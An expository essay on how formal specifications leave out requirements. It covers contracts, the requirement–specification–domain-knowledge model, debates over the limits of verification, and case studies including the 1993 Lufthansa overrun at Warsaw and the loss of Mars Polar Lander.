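# Specification brittleness in formal verification: the requirements that formal specifications leave out

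## What a formal proof establishes and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof, or an exhaustive search by machine, to show that a computer system meets a formal specification, which states what the system must do in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Engineers use it where a rare fault is expensive or deadly, such as in flight controls, operating-system kernels, compilers, and cryptographic code. A proof covers all inputs, whereas testing tries only a finite number of them. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning what users want into checkable specifications, makes the usual point that a program can pass every test and still go wrong on an input nobody tried.

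A formal proof shows only that a system meets its specification. The people who commission a system nearly always want more from it than anyone writes down, and the proof doesn't cover requirements left out of the specification.

### From a need to a running machine

In their university lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) describe a city that wants to raise money by charging for its parks. The city's need is money. The requirement, meaning what people want to be true in the world once the system is running, is that nobody enters a park without paying a dollar and that anyone who has paid may enter. A fence and a coin-operated turnstile could meet this requirement. The turnstile's specification refers only to what its controller can sense or move: if visitors have inserted more coins than the barrier has made turns, the barrier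 is unlocked.

Below the specification, an engineer may build a model, a simplified mathematical description of the controller (here, two counters and a lock). A programmer writes the code, a compiler translates it, and a processor connected to a real coin sensor and steel barrier runs the result.

Most proofs cover a single link of this chain, showing either that the model meets the specification or that the code does. If the proof is about the model, the code may still contain mistakes made in translating the model. A proof about the code still depends on assumptions about how the compiler, the processor and the coin sensor behave. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the proving software and the specification itself.

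Some projects have extended the proof down through the compiler to the machine code, which shrinks the trusted base, but the specification remains part of it. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues observe in *IronSpec*, a set of techniques for finding faults in specifications, that nobody can prove a specification correct. A proof needs two formal objects to compare, and the only thing above the specification is what people want, which isn't formal. One can write a more abstract specification and prove the first against it, but then the abstract one is itself unproved.

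Most of the labour goes into writing the model and the specifications. Rozier reports in *Specification* that writing them for one automated air traffic control system took over 100 person-hours, while checking them took less than ten hours of computer time. A follow-on study of a more complex version took over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks, which averaged about five minutes each.

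### Contracts, invariants and the tools that check them

The most common specification for a single piece of code is a pair of conditions: a precondition that must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition that the code guarantees afterwards. Programmers also call this pair a contract. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, trace the idea to Hoare's 1969 work and write it as the triple {P} F(x) {Q}, which means that if P is true of the input x, then Q is true of the input and the output once F has run.

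A proof about a loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. For example, a loop might go through a list of numbers and keep the largest so far in a variable m. Its invariant is "m is at least as large as every element visited". This is true at the start, when m holds the first element and the loop has visited nothing else. Each pass compares m with the next element and replaces m if that element is larger, so the invariant remains true. When the loop ends, it has visited the whole list, so m is at least as large as every element in it.

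Contracts suit code that takes an input, returns an output and stops. A turnstile controller runs for years, and its owners care about the order of events, which engineers describe in temporal logic. The formula □(p → ◇q), a common pattern that Rozier also uses, means that at every moment, if p holds, then q holds at that moment or some later one. If p is "a coin drops" and q is "the barrier unlocks", then whenever a coin drops, the barrier must eventually unlock, but the formula sets no deadline, so unlocking a week later would satisfy it.

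A model checker takes a model and a formula of this kind, explores every state the model can reach, and either confirms the formula or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. With an automatic program verifier such as Dafny, the programmer writes the contract and invariants beside the code, and the verifier turns all of it into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a person (or lately a language model) writes the proof, and a small trusted program checks each step. Using a proof assistant takes more work but puts few limits on what one can state.

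### The largest element of a list

One example is a function that receives a non-empty list of 32-bit integers and should return the largest. Prasetya and colleagues use a version of this example, as does *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training language models to write specifications for existing programs.

A first attempt at the postcondition might be that the result is at least as large as every element. The loop described above satisfies it. So does a program that ignores the list and returns 2,147,483,647, the largest number of this type. A verifier will prove that program correct, and with less trouble than the real one, since there is no loop and so no invariant to find. (With integers of unlimited size no constant would do, but "the largest element plus one" would.)

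A second clause can require the result to be in the list. The constant then fails on every list that does not contain it. The second clause is not enough on its own either, because a program that returns the smallest element satisfies it, as Prasetya and colleagues point out. Together, the two clauses allow exactly one result for any given list.

A program can still satisfy both clauses by changing the list. A verifier normally checks a postcondition against the data as they are after the program runs, so a program that overwrites every element with zero and then returns zero passes. A third clause, requiring the list to stay unchanged, rules this program out. Hardly anyone who asks for the largest element thinks to mention this. It is an implicit requirement, one that people would insist on if asked but that the specification does not state. Dafny supplies it by default, since a method may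 not write to an existing array unless its contract allows it.

| Program | Result is at least every element | ...and is in the list | ...and the list is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 2,147,483,647 | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Overwrites the list with zeros, returns 0 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Scans the list, returns the largest element | accepted | accepted | accepted |

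A specification is weak if some unwanted behaviour also satisfies it, and the contract is still weak in places. It doesn't limit time or memory, and it allows the program to copy the list to a public log. In Hoare's original logic, a program that never finishes satisfies any postcondition, although Huang and colleagues include termination in their definition. The precondition excludes empty lists, so the program may do anything when given one.

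The weakness also affects programs that call the function, because the verifier checks them using the function's contract and ignores its body. Huang and colleagues note that if the contract contains only the first clause, the verifier cannot prove that the value the caller receives is an element of the array, even when the function's code is correct. A weak postcondition is harder to catch than one that is too strict, because it makes the proof easier. A postcondition that is too strict makes the proof of a correct program fail, and somebody has to find out why.

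### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

Unlike the list function, a turnstile cannot do its whole job inside the computer. For systems like it, the standard account of the upper links is Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The paper separates the requirement R, the specification S and the domain knowledge K, which is what engineers take to be true of the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from the paper, distinguishes them by grammatical mood. Domain knowledge is in the indicative because it describes how the environment is, whatever the machine does. Requirements and specifications are in the optative, the mood used for wishes. According to Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997), a specification differs from other requirements in that an implementer can build the machine from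 it without knowing anything further about the environment.

The three fit together as

S, K ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. (Other writers use D or E for K.) In the park, K includes the statements that the barrier is the only way in or out, that the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow under, and that the power never fails. Without them, no rule about coins and locks implies anything about who is in the park. In Zave's own summary of the paper, the environment is for requirements "not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The work on requirements is complete when engineers have found a suitable S and K, and the rest, in the view of *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), is largely a technical matter of implementing S.

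S and K must also be consistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so without this condition every inconsistent specification would count as a solution, as *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) points out.

Formal verification usually provides a machine-checked proof that the program meets S, but not the separate argument that S and K yield R. Engineers tend to make that argument in prose, if at all. Godfrey and colleagues concede that their own, from the rules of a traffic light to the absence of collisions, works only "in a hand-wavy way". Specification brittleness is the condition in which the machine-checked proof stays valid while the system fails its users, because the specification left out something they needed or the proof relied on a false assumption. This means that R is incomplete, K is false, or S is too weak.

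The park's requirement R is incomplete because it covers entry but not exit, and the barrier is the only way out. A turnstile that charges visitors a second dollar to leave, or traps those who have no change, still satisfies R.

A visitor with a ladder can make K false, but K can also be false in less obvious ways. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, describes an electronic handbrake that should release exactly when the driver wants to start. The controller cannot sense what the driver wants, so the designers reason through a chain of equivalences: the driver wants to start if and only if the driver presses the accelerator, which happens if and only if the motor speeds up, which happens if and only if a sensor variable reads "up". They conclude that the controller should release the brake when the variable reads "up". The derivation is valid, but the second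 equivalence is false. A car's air conditioner also makes the motor speed up when it starts, so on a hot day the brake can release when the driver doesn't intend to move. Van Lamsweerde proposes either excluding the air conditioner explicitly or giving the driver a button. A similar false equivalence, between turning wheels and a moving aeroplane, may have contributed to an airliner's accident on a wet runway in Warsaw.

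Read literally, the turnstile's specification is too weak. It states when the barrier must be unlocked but not when it must be locked, so a controller that never locks the barrier satisfies it. The specification also needs to require that the barrier be locked at all other times.

Anyone who tried to derive R from S and K would discover this last fault, because R does not follow. Godfrey and colleagues suggest checking whether the requirements are wrong or unreasonable, whether the system does too little, or whether the engineers have assumed too little about the environment. If R is incomplete or K is false, the derivation still succeeds and does not reveal the fault.

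### Two senses of "complete"

Researchers who measure how much a specification allows often use the term "completeness", but not all in the same sense. A specification can be treated as the set of input–output pairs it allows, ⟦S⟧. Huang and colleagues compare this set with the set of a given program's behaviours, ⟦P⟧. They call the specification sound if it allows everything the program does (⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧), which is what a verifier proves, and complete if it allows nothing else (⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧). *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares ⟦S⟧ with what the user intends. It reverses the terms, calling a specification sound if every behaviour it allows is intended, and complete if it allows every intended behaviour. The clause "the result is at least every element" is therefore sound but incomplete for Huang and colleagues,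 and complete but unsound for Dai and colleagues. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well language models write specifications, also classes weak postconditions as soundness failures.

A specification can be complete relative to an implementation or relative to intent, and this distinction matters more than the terminology. It is complete relative to an implementation when it allows only the behaviour of a particular program. It is complete relative to intent when it allows no behaviour that the system's owners would reject, a property Dai and colleagues call soundness.

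A specification can be complete relative to intent without being complete relative to the implementation, and vice versa. Suppose the function returned the position of the largest element, and the largest value occurred twice. If the owners accept either position, a contract that allows both is complete relative to intent. If the program always returns the first, the same contract is incomplete relative to the implementation. Conversely, the example program of Huang and colleagues returns −1 for an empty array, and their complete specification requires that result. If the owners wanted an error message instead, the specification requires a bug. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe their notions as "program-relative" and do not try to infer an intent that the code does not contain.

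The implementation is an attractive standard for judging a specification because a computer can run it. Intent, as Dai and colleagues put it, is known only to the user, and no tool can automatically check a formula against it. Benchmarks therefore use substitutes for intent. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), for instance, counts a set of postconditions as complete if it passes all the tests and rejects every mutant of the target method, meaning every copy with a small deliberate change. Such a score measures how tightly the postconditions fit the reference code, so it reflects intent only to the extent that the code does what its owners want.

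## How requirements get left out

Berry, in *Formal Methods*, distinguishes errors of commission, where a specification gets a situation wrong, from errors of omission, where it leaves the situation out. A specification that wrongly requires an aircraft engine to shut down when it is in an inconsistent state contains an error of commission. Errors of commission often contradict another part of the specification, so people find them when they try to prove that its parts are consistent. Such a proof doesn't reveal an omission, because an omission contradicts nothing. Berry reports that between 65 and 85% of errors enter a system while people determine and write down the requirements, against about 25% during coding. These figures rely on a 1981 textbook and do not separate omissions from other mistakes, so they are only a rough guide.

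### Kinds of omission

A postcondition may be too weak. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) describes a program that should factor a number C. The specification requires two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 still satisfies the specification. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules that out, but then a prime such as 13 has no acceptable answer, so the specification also needs a precondition.

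People also forget to specify what must stay the same. Suppose the contract for a bank transfer requires the sender's balance to fall by the amount transferred and the recipient's to rise by it. A program that does this and also empties every other account satisfies the contract. The contract lacks a frame condition, a statement that everything the operation isn't meant to change keeps its old value. In the example of finding the largest element, the clause requiring the list to stay unchanged was also a frame condition.

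Sometimes the specification uses an idealised quantity where the machine has a limited one. For example, a binary search through a sorted list repeatedly computes the midpoint of two positions as (low + high) / 2. With mathematical integers, the midpoint always lies between the two positions. On a machine whose signed 32-bit integers wrap around, the positions 1.4 billion and 1.6 billion add up to −1,294,967,296, and the program looks for an element at a negative position. A proof about unbounded integers cannot catch this error, because unbounded integers never overflow. Paulson (2025) points out in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that programmers make many such assumptions knowing that they are false, such as that the hardware never fails or that nobody can break the encryption. He adds that each assumption needs attention somewhere, though not necessarily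 from a proof.

Other requirements cannot go into the specification because its vocabulary has no term for them. A contract that relates inputs to outputs cannot express limits on time, memory or heat. For example, a contract may require a function to return "true" exactly when a typed password matches the stored one. A program that compares them character by character and stops at the first difference satisfies this contract. But it runs longer the more leading characters are right, so an attacker who can time it precisely can find the password one character at a time. Ruling this out requires a model that includes running time. According to Paulson, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a complete functional proof, still test its timing and performance. Physical systems can have the same problem. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal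 and don't change for cyclists, because a bicycle doesn't contain enough iron.

Requirements also get left out because nobody thought of the situations they would cover. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people who assessed the threat discounted the report because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have exposed the problem. The designers had not thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of the specification too. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for mathematicians, Barwise attributes many "bugs" in released programs to the same cause. The program does what its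 programmers planned, but in circumstances or for uses that they had not foreseen.

A requirement can also get lost on the way from prose into logic. "Some backup server is running" might become

∃x (backup(x) → running(x))

which means that there is some x such that, if x is a backup server, x is running. Logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so any machine that isn't a backup server makes the formula true, including the office printer. The correct formula has "and" in place of the arrow. Barwise, a logician, says that such translation errors are not uncommon. Even the standard rules for words like "all" and "some" took logicians many attempts, and many published versions were wrong. People also misread temporal logic, as several studies have found.

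### Why readers do not notice

Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract requires an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a power use of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could satisfy it, and so could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or one that flings projectiles when somebody opens the door. Buyers don't exclude these things and normally don't need to, because people use common sense when they read contracts.

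A formula permits whatever it does not forbid, including behavior that background knowledge would rule out. Human readers supply what the writer evidently meant, a habit they carry over from prose. A reviewer who knows what a refrigerator is will take the four conditions in its specification as a description of one. The missing conditions are then hard to see because the reviewer has already filled them in.

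Common sense also covers how people will use the product. If a customer unplugs the refrigerator or puts a hot toaster inside it, the temperature leaves the permitted range, but nobody would blame the manufacturer. The literal contract is too strict in these cases, just as it is too weak about projectiles.

Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of how to find out what a system should do, call this background tacit knowledge. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues note in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that it lets people communicate without spelling everything out, but only if they share it. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) is named after the category missing from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. An unknown known is something that the customer knows but the analyst never hears. According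 to Sawyer and colleagues, the customer may withhold it to gain some advantage, not realise that it matters, try and fail to put it into words, or not be aware of knowing it.

Experts in the same field may overestimate how many assumptions they share. A start-up designing an Ethernet switching hub hired Berry to help write its requirements, although he protested that he knew nothing about networking. He found that the engineers used the same words in slightly different senses, and that none of them knew what the others were assuming. He says he did better there than he usually does in his own field, and he recommends that every team include a "smart ignoramus" who is not afraid to ask basic questions. This is one consultant's account of his own success, but a field study offers some support. To learn what maritime surveyors know, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and unknowns*,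 combined nine interviews with over 80 hours of observation. They concluded that watching people work is expensive but uncovers essential information.

### Systems that may have no specification

A patient analyst may be able to get tacit knowledge out of the person who has it. But when Mike Dodds of the formal-methods company Galois asks clients whether the specification should allow some behaviour, they often tell him that they have never thought about it. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay that grew out of a talk in late 2024, he argues that most systems have no precise and coherent specification to discover.

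Clients have many partial specifications, such as slide decks, tests, user stories and the behavior of the old system. One client may offer two slides and another 7,000 pages of semi-structured prose. If Dodds reports that the system departs from such a document, the client tends to answer that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that six months ago. Informal documents can be wrong and still be useful, since they are meant to help people talk to each other.

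Dodds gives five marks of a useful formal specification. It is mathematically clean, and people or tools can easily reason with it. The system it describes has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens at that boundary. Designers and users agree that the system should match the specification. The specification stays much the same when the system changes.

Compilers have all five. The meanings of the source language and the machine language can be defined mathematically, and the specification is that the translated program must behave as the original does. Users care about the translation, not how the compiler works internally, and a new optimisation does not change the specification. Cryptographic libraries compute mathematically defined functions, and a faster version must still compute the same ones. A microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system, has a boundary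 made up of a short list of calls that other programs can use. These three kinds of software are also the field's success stories, and Dodds thinks this is not a coincidence. He grants that they are easy to specify only with today's tools, after half a century of work.

Galois spent several years formalising the PDF document format under SafeDocs, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, to do it. PDF has a well-maintained standard and many implementations, but according to Dodds, the resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they ought to do.

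Dodds blames the incentives of the people who make PDF readers. If a file doesn't open, the user blames the reader rather than the program that produced the file. Every reader therefore repairs faulty files in its own way, and two readers may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection, some files are clearly malicious and some follow the standard closely, but nobody can say whether the majority are good or bad. PDF lacks agreement about which files are good, and a better notation would not have supplied it. It is less certain how far this lesson extends, because Dodds bases his claim about "most systems" on one failed project and long consulting experience, not on a survey.

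Broy, Ruess and Shankar (2025), in *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, also regard specification as the weak point of formal verification. They argue that errors occur in specifications at least as often as in code, and that most verification happens after the worst design mistakes have been made. They want engineers to write and check the specification first, then generate the code from it. To support this, they propose "big" specifications of the components that other software depends on. They estimate that eight to ten of these, designed to fit together, would take 100 to 120 person-years.

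Broy and colleagues disagree with Dodds less than they seem to. They name processor instruction sets, separation kernels, cryptographic libraries, real-time operating systems, databases and compilers, and Dodds would expect most of these to have a specification. He too thinks that verifying such systems is "merely expensive". They do disagree about PDF. Broy and colleagues describe a tool from the research institute SRI that turns standards documents, including PDF's, into formal models and traces how a proposed change would affect an implementation. This would help the people who maintain the standard, but Dodds is concerned with the files and readers that depart from it. A formal version of the standard would settle their status only if the makers of PDF readers agreed to reject faulty files, and their customers would punish them for that. Broy and colleagues themselves call the development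 of big specifications "largely a social process".

Dodds doubts that a rigorous specification at the start would be worth its cost for most systems. By contrast, Broy and colleagues cite an estimate that fixing poor software costs over $1 trillion a year in the United States alone. But that sum covers all software, including the applications that Dodds thinks nobody can specify, while the 100 to 120 person-years that Broy and colleagues estimate would cover about ten infrastructure components. Their case is strong for those components and for formats that nobody has deployed yet, but weaker for everything else.

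Keles (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, written after a year in which AI had made proofs far more plentiful. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Designing a good seat involves guidelines and taste, but there is no formula for it. Keles would therefore name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A system without a complete specification can still have a precise partial one. Dodds's example is the Rust programming language, whose compiler enforces the single property that a program will not cause memory errors, whatever else it does.

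### The argument that no proof can reach intent

Every system has a gap between what people want and what its formal specification requires. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) point out that the step from one to the other must be informal. They add that a proof is valuable only if the program and the specification come from independent sources. In practice, programmers revise each in light of the other, and a specification adjusted to fit the code can leave out whatever the code leaves out.

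Smith illustrates this with three boxes: the program, the model and the world. The model is a simplified account of the world, and people write both the program and the specification in its terms. A proof shows that the program and the specification are compatible, which Smith would call "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He says that there is no mathematical theory of how the model relates to the world, and that most failures like the one at Thule arise from that relationship. A better model cannot solve this problem, because models work by ignoring things.

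"Intent" is also indefinite. In another of Smith's examples, the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The designers ask for radar monitoring, a company agrees to respond to six radar patterns, and a technician writes code to tell two volts from four. The program could follow the technician's instructions without doing what anyone else wanted.

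People often confuse Smith's argument with a different one by the philosopher James Fetzer. In Fetzer (1988), *Program verification*, he argues that one can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause physical events in a machine. He concludes that verification cannot guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. The gap Fetzer describes is at the bottom of the chain, between the code and the hardware, while Smith's is at the top, so a computer that never malfunctioned would close only Fetzer's.

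Fetzer's article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field claimed absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that some of the field's founders had, and that he objected only to pursuing verification in the false belief that it gives a guarantee. In a mailing-list message titled *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) gives a valid counterexample to the claim that verification is impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. But this works only because the specification forbids nothing.

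Barwise's more useful reply was that Fetzer's objection applies to all applied mathematics. Any theorem about a bridge or an orbit is really about a model, and only experience can show that the model fits. Models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines and understand them. Barwise is much less confident about modelling a computer's surroundings, though proving that a whole system does its job also requires a model of its environment and its users, including what they believe and want. He writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. He therefore largely agrees with Smith, whose paper he cites, about the gap between a specification and the world in which the system is used.

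John McCarthy's *The very idea of program verification* (1989), a draft reply to Fetzer, tries to show how to handle the gap between a formal specification and what people need from the program. It considers two specifications for a program that clears aeroplanes to land. The first relates the program's inputs to its outputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The second is that the aeroplanes land safely. This can be proved only within a theory of pilots, radios and aircraft, with assumptions such as that the pilots obey and that every aeroplane nearby uses the system. The proof has the structure of Zave and Jackson's S, K ⊢ R, in which the specification S and domain knowledge K together imply the requirement R, but no proof establishes that the list of assumptions is complete. McCarthy accepted that a specification may fail to describe what the customer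 wanted, and suggested writing redundant specifications.

Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, gave Paulson a list of what the project still tests. The list includes tests of verified code to confirm that the kernel's interface is what its designers intended, which no proof could confirm.

De Millo and colleagues also wrongly predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real-life program. By the time Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan reassessed their paper, researchers had verified optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. But those proofs do not address the informal step from requirement to specification.

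### What people learn by writing one

Defenders of verification often answer that writing a specification is worth the effort even before anyone proves anything, because it exposes mistakes. Even Smith agrees that, although a proof would not reveal that the factoring program returns 1 and 14, people often discover such mistakes while attempting one because they have to state their model in full.

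Berry agrees that writing formal specifications helps but doubts the usual explanation. He argues that someone who writes a formal specification and then a program has worked through the problem twice, and that people do better the second time. Informal prose followed by code doesn't have the same effect, because prose lets the writer skip details. Berry expects "absolutely superb results" from writing the program twice, at about double the cost, which is roughly his estimate for a formal specification plus code. He also reports Martin Feather's suggestion that the successes may be due more to the people than to the methods, because people who like formal methods tend to be good at abstraction and at spotting inconsistencies. Berry offers no experiment that separates these explanations.

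The other advantage is that reviewers have less to read. They can skip the proof, which a machine has checked, and often the code, and concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. How much this saves depends on the system. Rust's rule about memory errors fits in a sentence, but De Millo and colleagues say that specifications of real-world systems are often about as large as the systems themselves. They mention that the French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates. A formal text may also be harder for the customer to read than the prose it replaces. Berry quotes a colleague, Oded Sudarsky, who warns that formalising a misunderstanding doesn't remove it and makes it harder to recognise.

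Berry also saw a risk in automation. If much of the benefit comes from people thinking the problem through, a theorem prover that spares them that thinking may make them less likely to discover a missing requirement.

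## Requirement faults in aircraft and spacecraft

Engineers have rarely proved aircraft or spacecraft software correct, so accidents involving it seldom show a proof failing, but they do show what a proof would have missed. In four accidents between 1993 and 2008, the software largely met its requirements. A proof of correctness against those requirements would have succeeded with the fault still in place.

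### Lufthansa 2904 at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 flying from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died, a passenger and one of the pilots. The Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) republished in transcription, reconstructs the landing second by second.

The A320 has three main ways to stop. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Reverse thrust in the air can be catastrophic. In 1991 a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 deployed in flight over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The A320's computers therefore kept the spoilers and reversers locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. According to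 the accident report, the conditions were:

- **Spoilers:** the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Reversers:** the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed.
- **Brakes:** the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes, so compressing two took at least 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9-tonne weight. The accident report is inconsistent about the brakes. In its narrative, they engaged only once wheel speed reached 72 knots, but its technical description explicitly rules out that condition. The technical description is more specific and probably right.

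Other pilots had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right gear touched first.

| Time | Event | Distance along runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | Right main gear on the ground | 770 m | 170 knots |
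| 15:33:52 | Crew set reverser levers to full | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 15:33:57 | Left main gear on the ground | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 15:33:59 | Spoilers fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 15:34:02 | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 15:34:19 | End of runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

The aircraft rolled for nine seconds with its spoilers and reversers locked, and the crew could not override the lock. It had 2,030 metres of runway left when it first touched down and 1,275 metres when the left shock absorber compressed. Judging by how quickly it slowed afterwards, it would have needed roughly 1,800 to 2,000 metres to stop from 170 knots, so earlier braking might just have kept it on the runway. The estimate is crude because the tyres would have gripped less while the wings still carried most of the weight.

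### Jackson's derivation

Michael Jackson, whose work with Pamela Zave separated requirements from specifications, turned the reverser logic into a small textbook example. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are Requirements?*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a version of it. The simplified aircraft has a sensor that emits pulses as the wheels turn, and the engineers reason as follows:

- **Requirement R:** reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
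- **Domain assumption K₁:** the sensor emits pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **Domain assumption K₂:** the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **Specification S:** reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the sensor emits pulses.

Under S, reverse thrust is enabled if and only if there are wheel pulses. Under K₁, there are pulses if and only if the wheels are turning, and under K₂, the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. R follows from these three statements, and a proof assistant would accept the argument. It would also accept a proof that the controller meets S.

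K₂ is false on a wet runway. A tyre that rides up on a film of water (aquaplaning) may turn slowly or not at all while the aircraft moves at full speed. Then there are no pulses, so the controller correctly keeps reverse thrust disabled just when the pilots need it.

K₂ combines two claims, and only one of them fails here. Turning wheels may still show that the aircraft is on the runway, but being on the runway doesn't guarantee that the wheels turn. How the accident is classified depends on how the requirement R is worded. Easterbrook writes that reverse thrust may be enabled *only* when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The aircraft at Warsaw satisfied that requirement, as would one whose reversers never work. On this wording, the fault is that R is incomplete, because it rules out reverse thrust in the air but doesn't require any on the ground. If R instead required reverse thrust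 to be enabled whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, and only then, R would be adequate and the fault would be that K₂ is false.

The logic for the real reversers used the shock absorbers instead of wheel speed, on the assumption that the aircraft is on the runway if and only if both absorbers are compressed. That assumption failed because the aircraft was banked and fast, and it could have failed on a dry runway too. Water affected the brakes and the spoilers' alternative condition. According to another account in the University of Bielefeld's collection, the light load on the gear and the flooded runway together made the tyres aquaplane, so the wheels did not reach the required speed. The simplified example gets the mechanism wrong, but the real logic had the same weakness. In both, as with the electronic handbrake, the engineers used a fact that the computer can sense in place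 of one that it cannot.

Jackson describes a similar substitution at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel was supposed to show whether a valve was shut, but it actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. The light indicated that the valve was shut when it was open.

Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain properties, which hold because of natural laws, from domain hypotheses, which describe the world but may fail. The assumption that wheels turn when an aircraft moves on a runway is a domain hypothesis, although it can look like a physical law, because it depends on tyres, water and load.

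A textbook section, O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, sums up the case as "The software worked, but the system failed" and says the inquiry found that the braking software met its specification. The investigators, however, found the aircraft serviceable, treated the lock as a design feature, and named the crew's decisions as the cause, above all the decision to continue a landing that was too fast and too far down the runway when they could still have gone around. They listed the lock and gaps in the operating manual as factors that had also affected the crew's actions. The requirement was therefore faulty, but the fault became dangerous only after several other things had gone wrong.

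The missing requirement was that the crew can use the spoilers and reversers once the aircraft is rolling on the runway, even if one landing gear carries little weight. An airline pilot could have supplied it, because landing on one gear first is an ordinary way to handle a crosswind.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, shortly before it was due to land. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so nobody knows for certain what happened. A review board under John Casani concluded in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) that the most probable cause was software shutting down the descent engines too early.

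Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still on its parachute, and tests showed that the jolt of unfolding could produce a brief false touchdown signal. The software read the sensors 100 times a second. Two positive readings in a row from one leg set an indicator in memory, and nothing cleared it when the signal stopped.

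At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It first checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that showed contact at that moment. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed. The software then read the stored indicator, which still recorded a touchdown, and would have cut the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

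The engineers had tried to prevent the problem. A system-level requirement stated that the software should start reading the sensors early, to keep the processor's workload constant, but should not use the data until the lander was close to the ground. The restriction was meant to keep out false signals, but this purpose was not stated, and the corresponding software requirements omitted the restriction. A program could therefore satisfy every software requirement and still shut down the engines at 40 metres.

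Trying to prove that the program met the system-level requirement might have exposed the fault, but only if the person formalising it had taken "use" to cover when the data was recorded as well as when the program consulted it. The program consulted the indicator at 40 metres, as the requirement allowed, but the indicator held data from 1,500 metres. Someone who didn't know about the jolt could reasonably have formalised the requirement as a limit on when the engines may shut down, and the program met that limit.

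Testing could also have found the fault. But the touchdown sensors were miswired during the system test because of a design error, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

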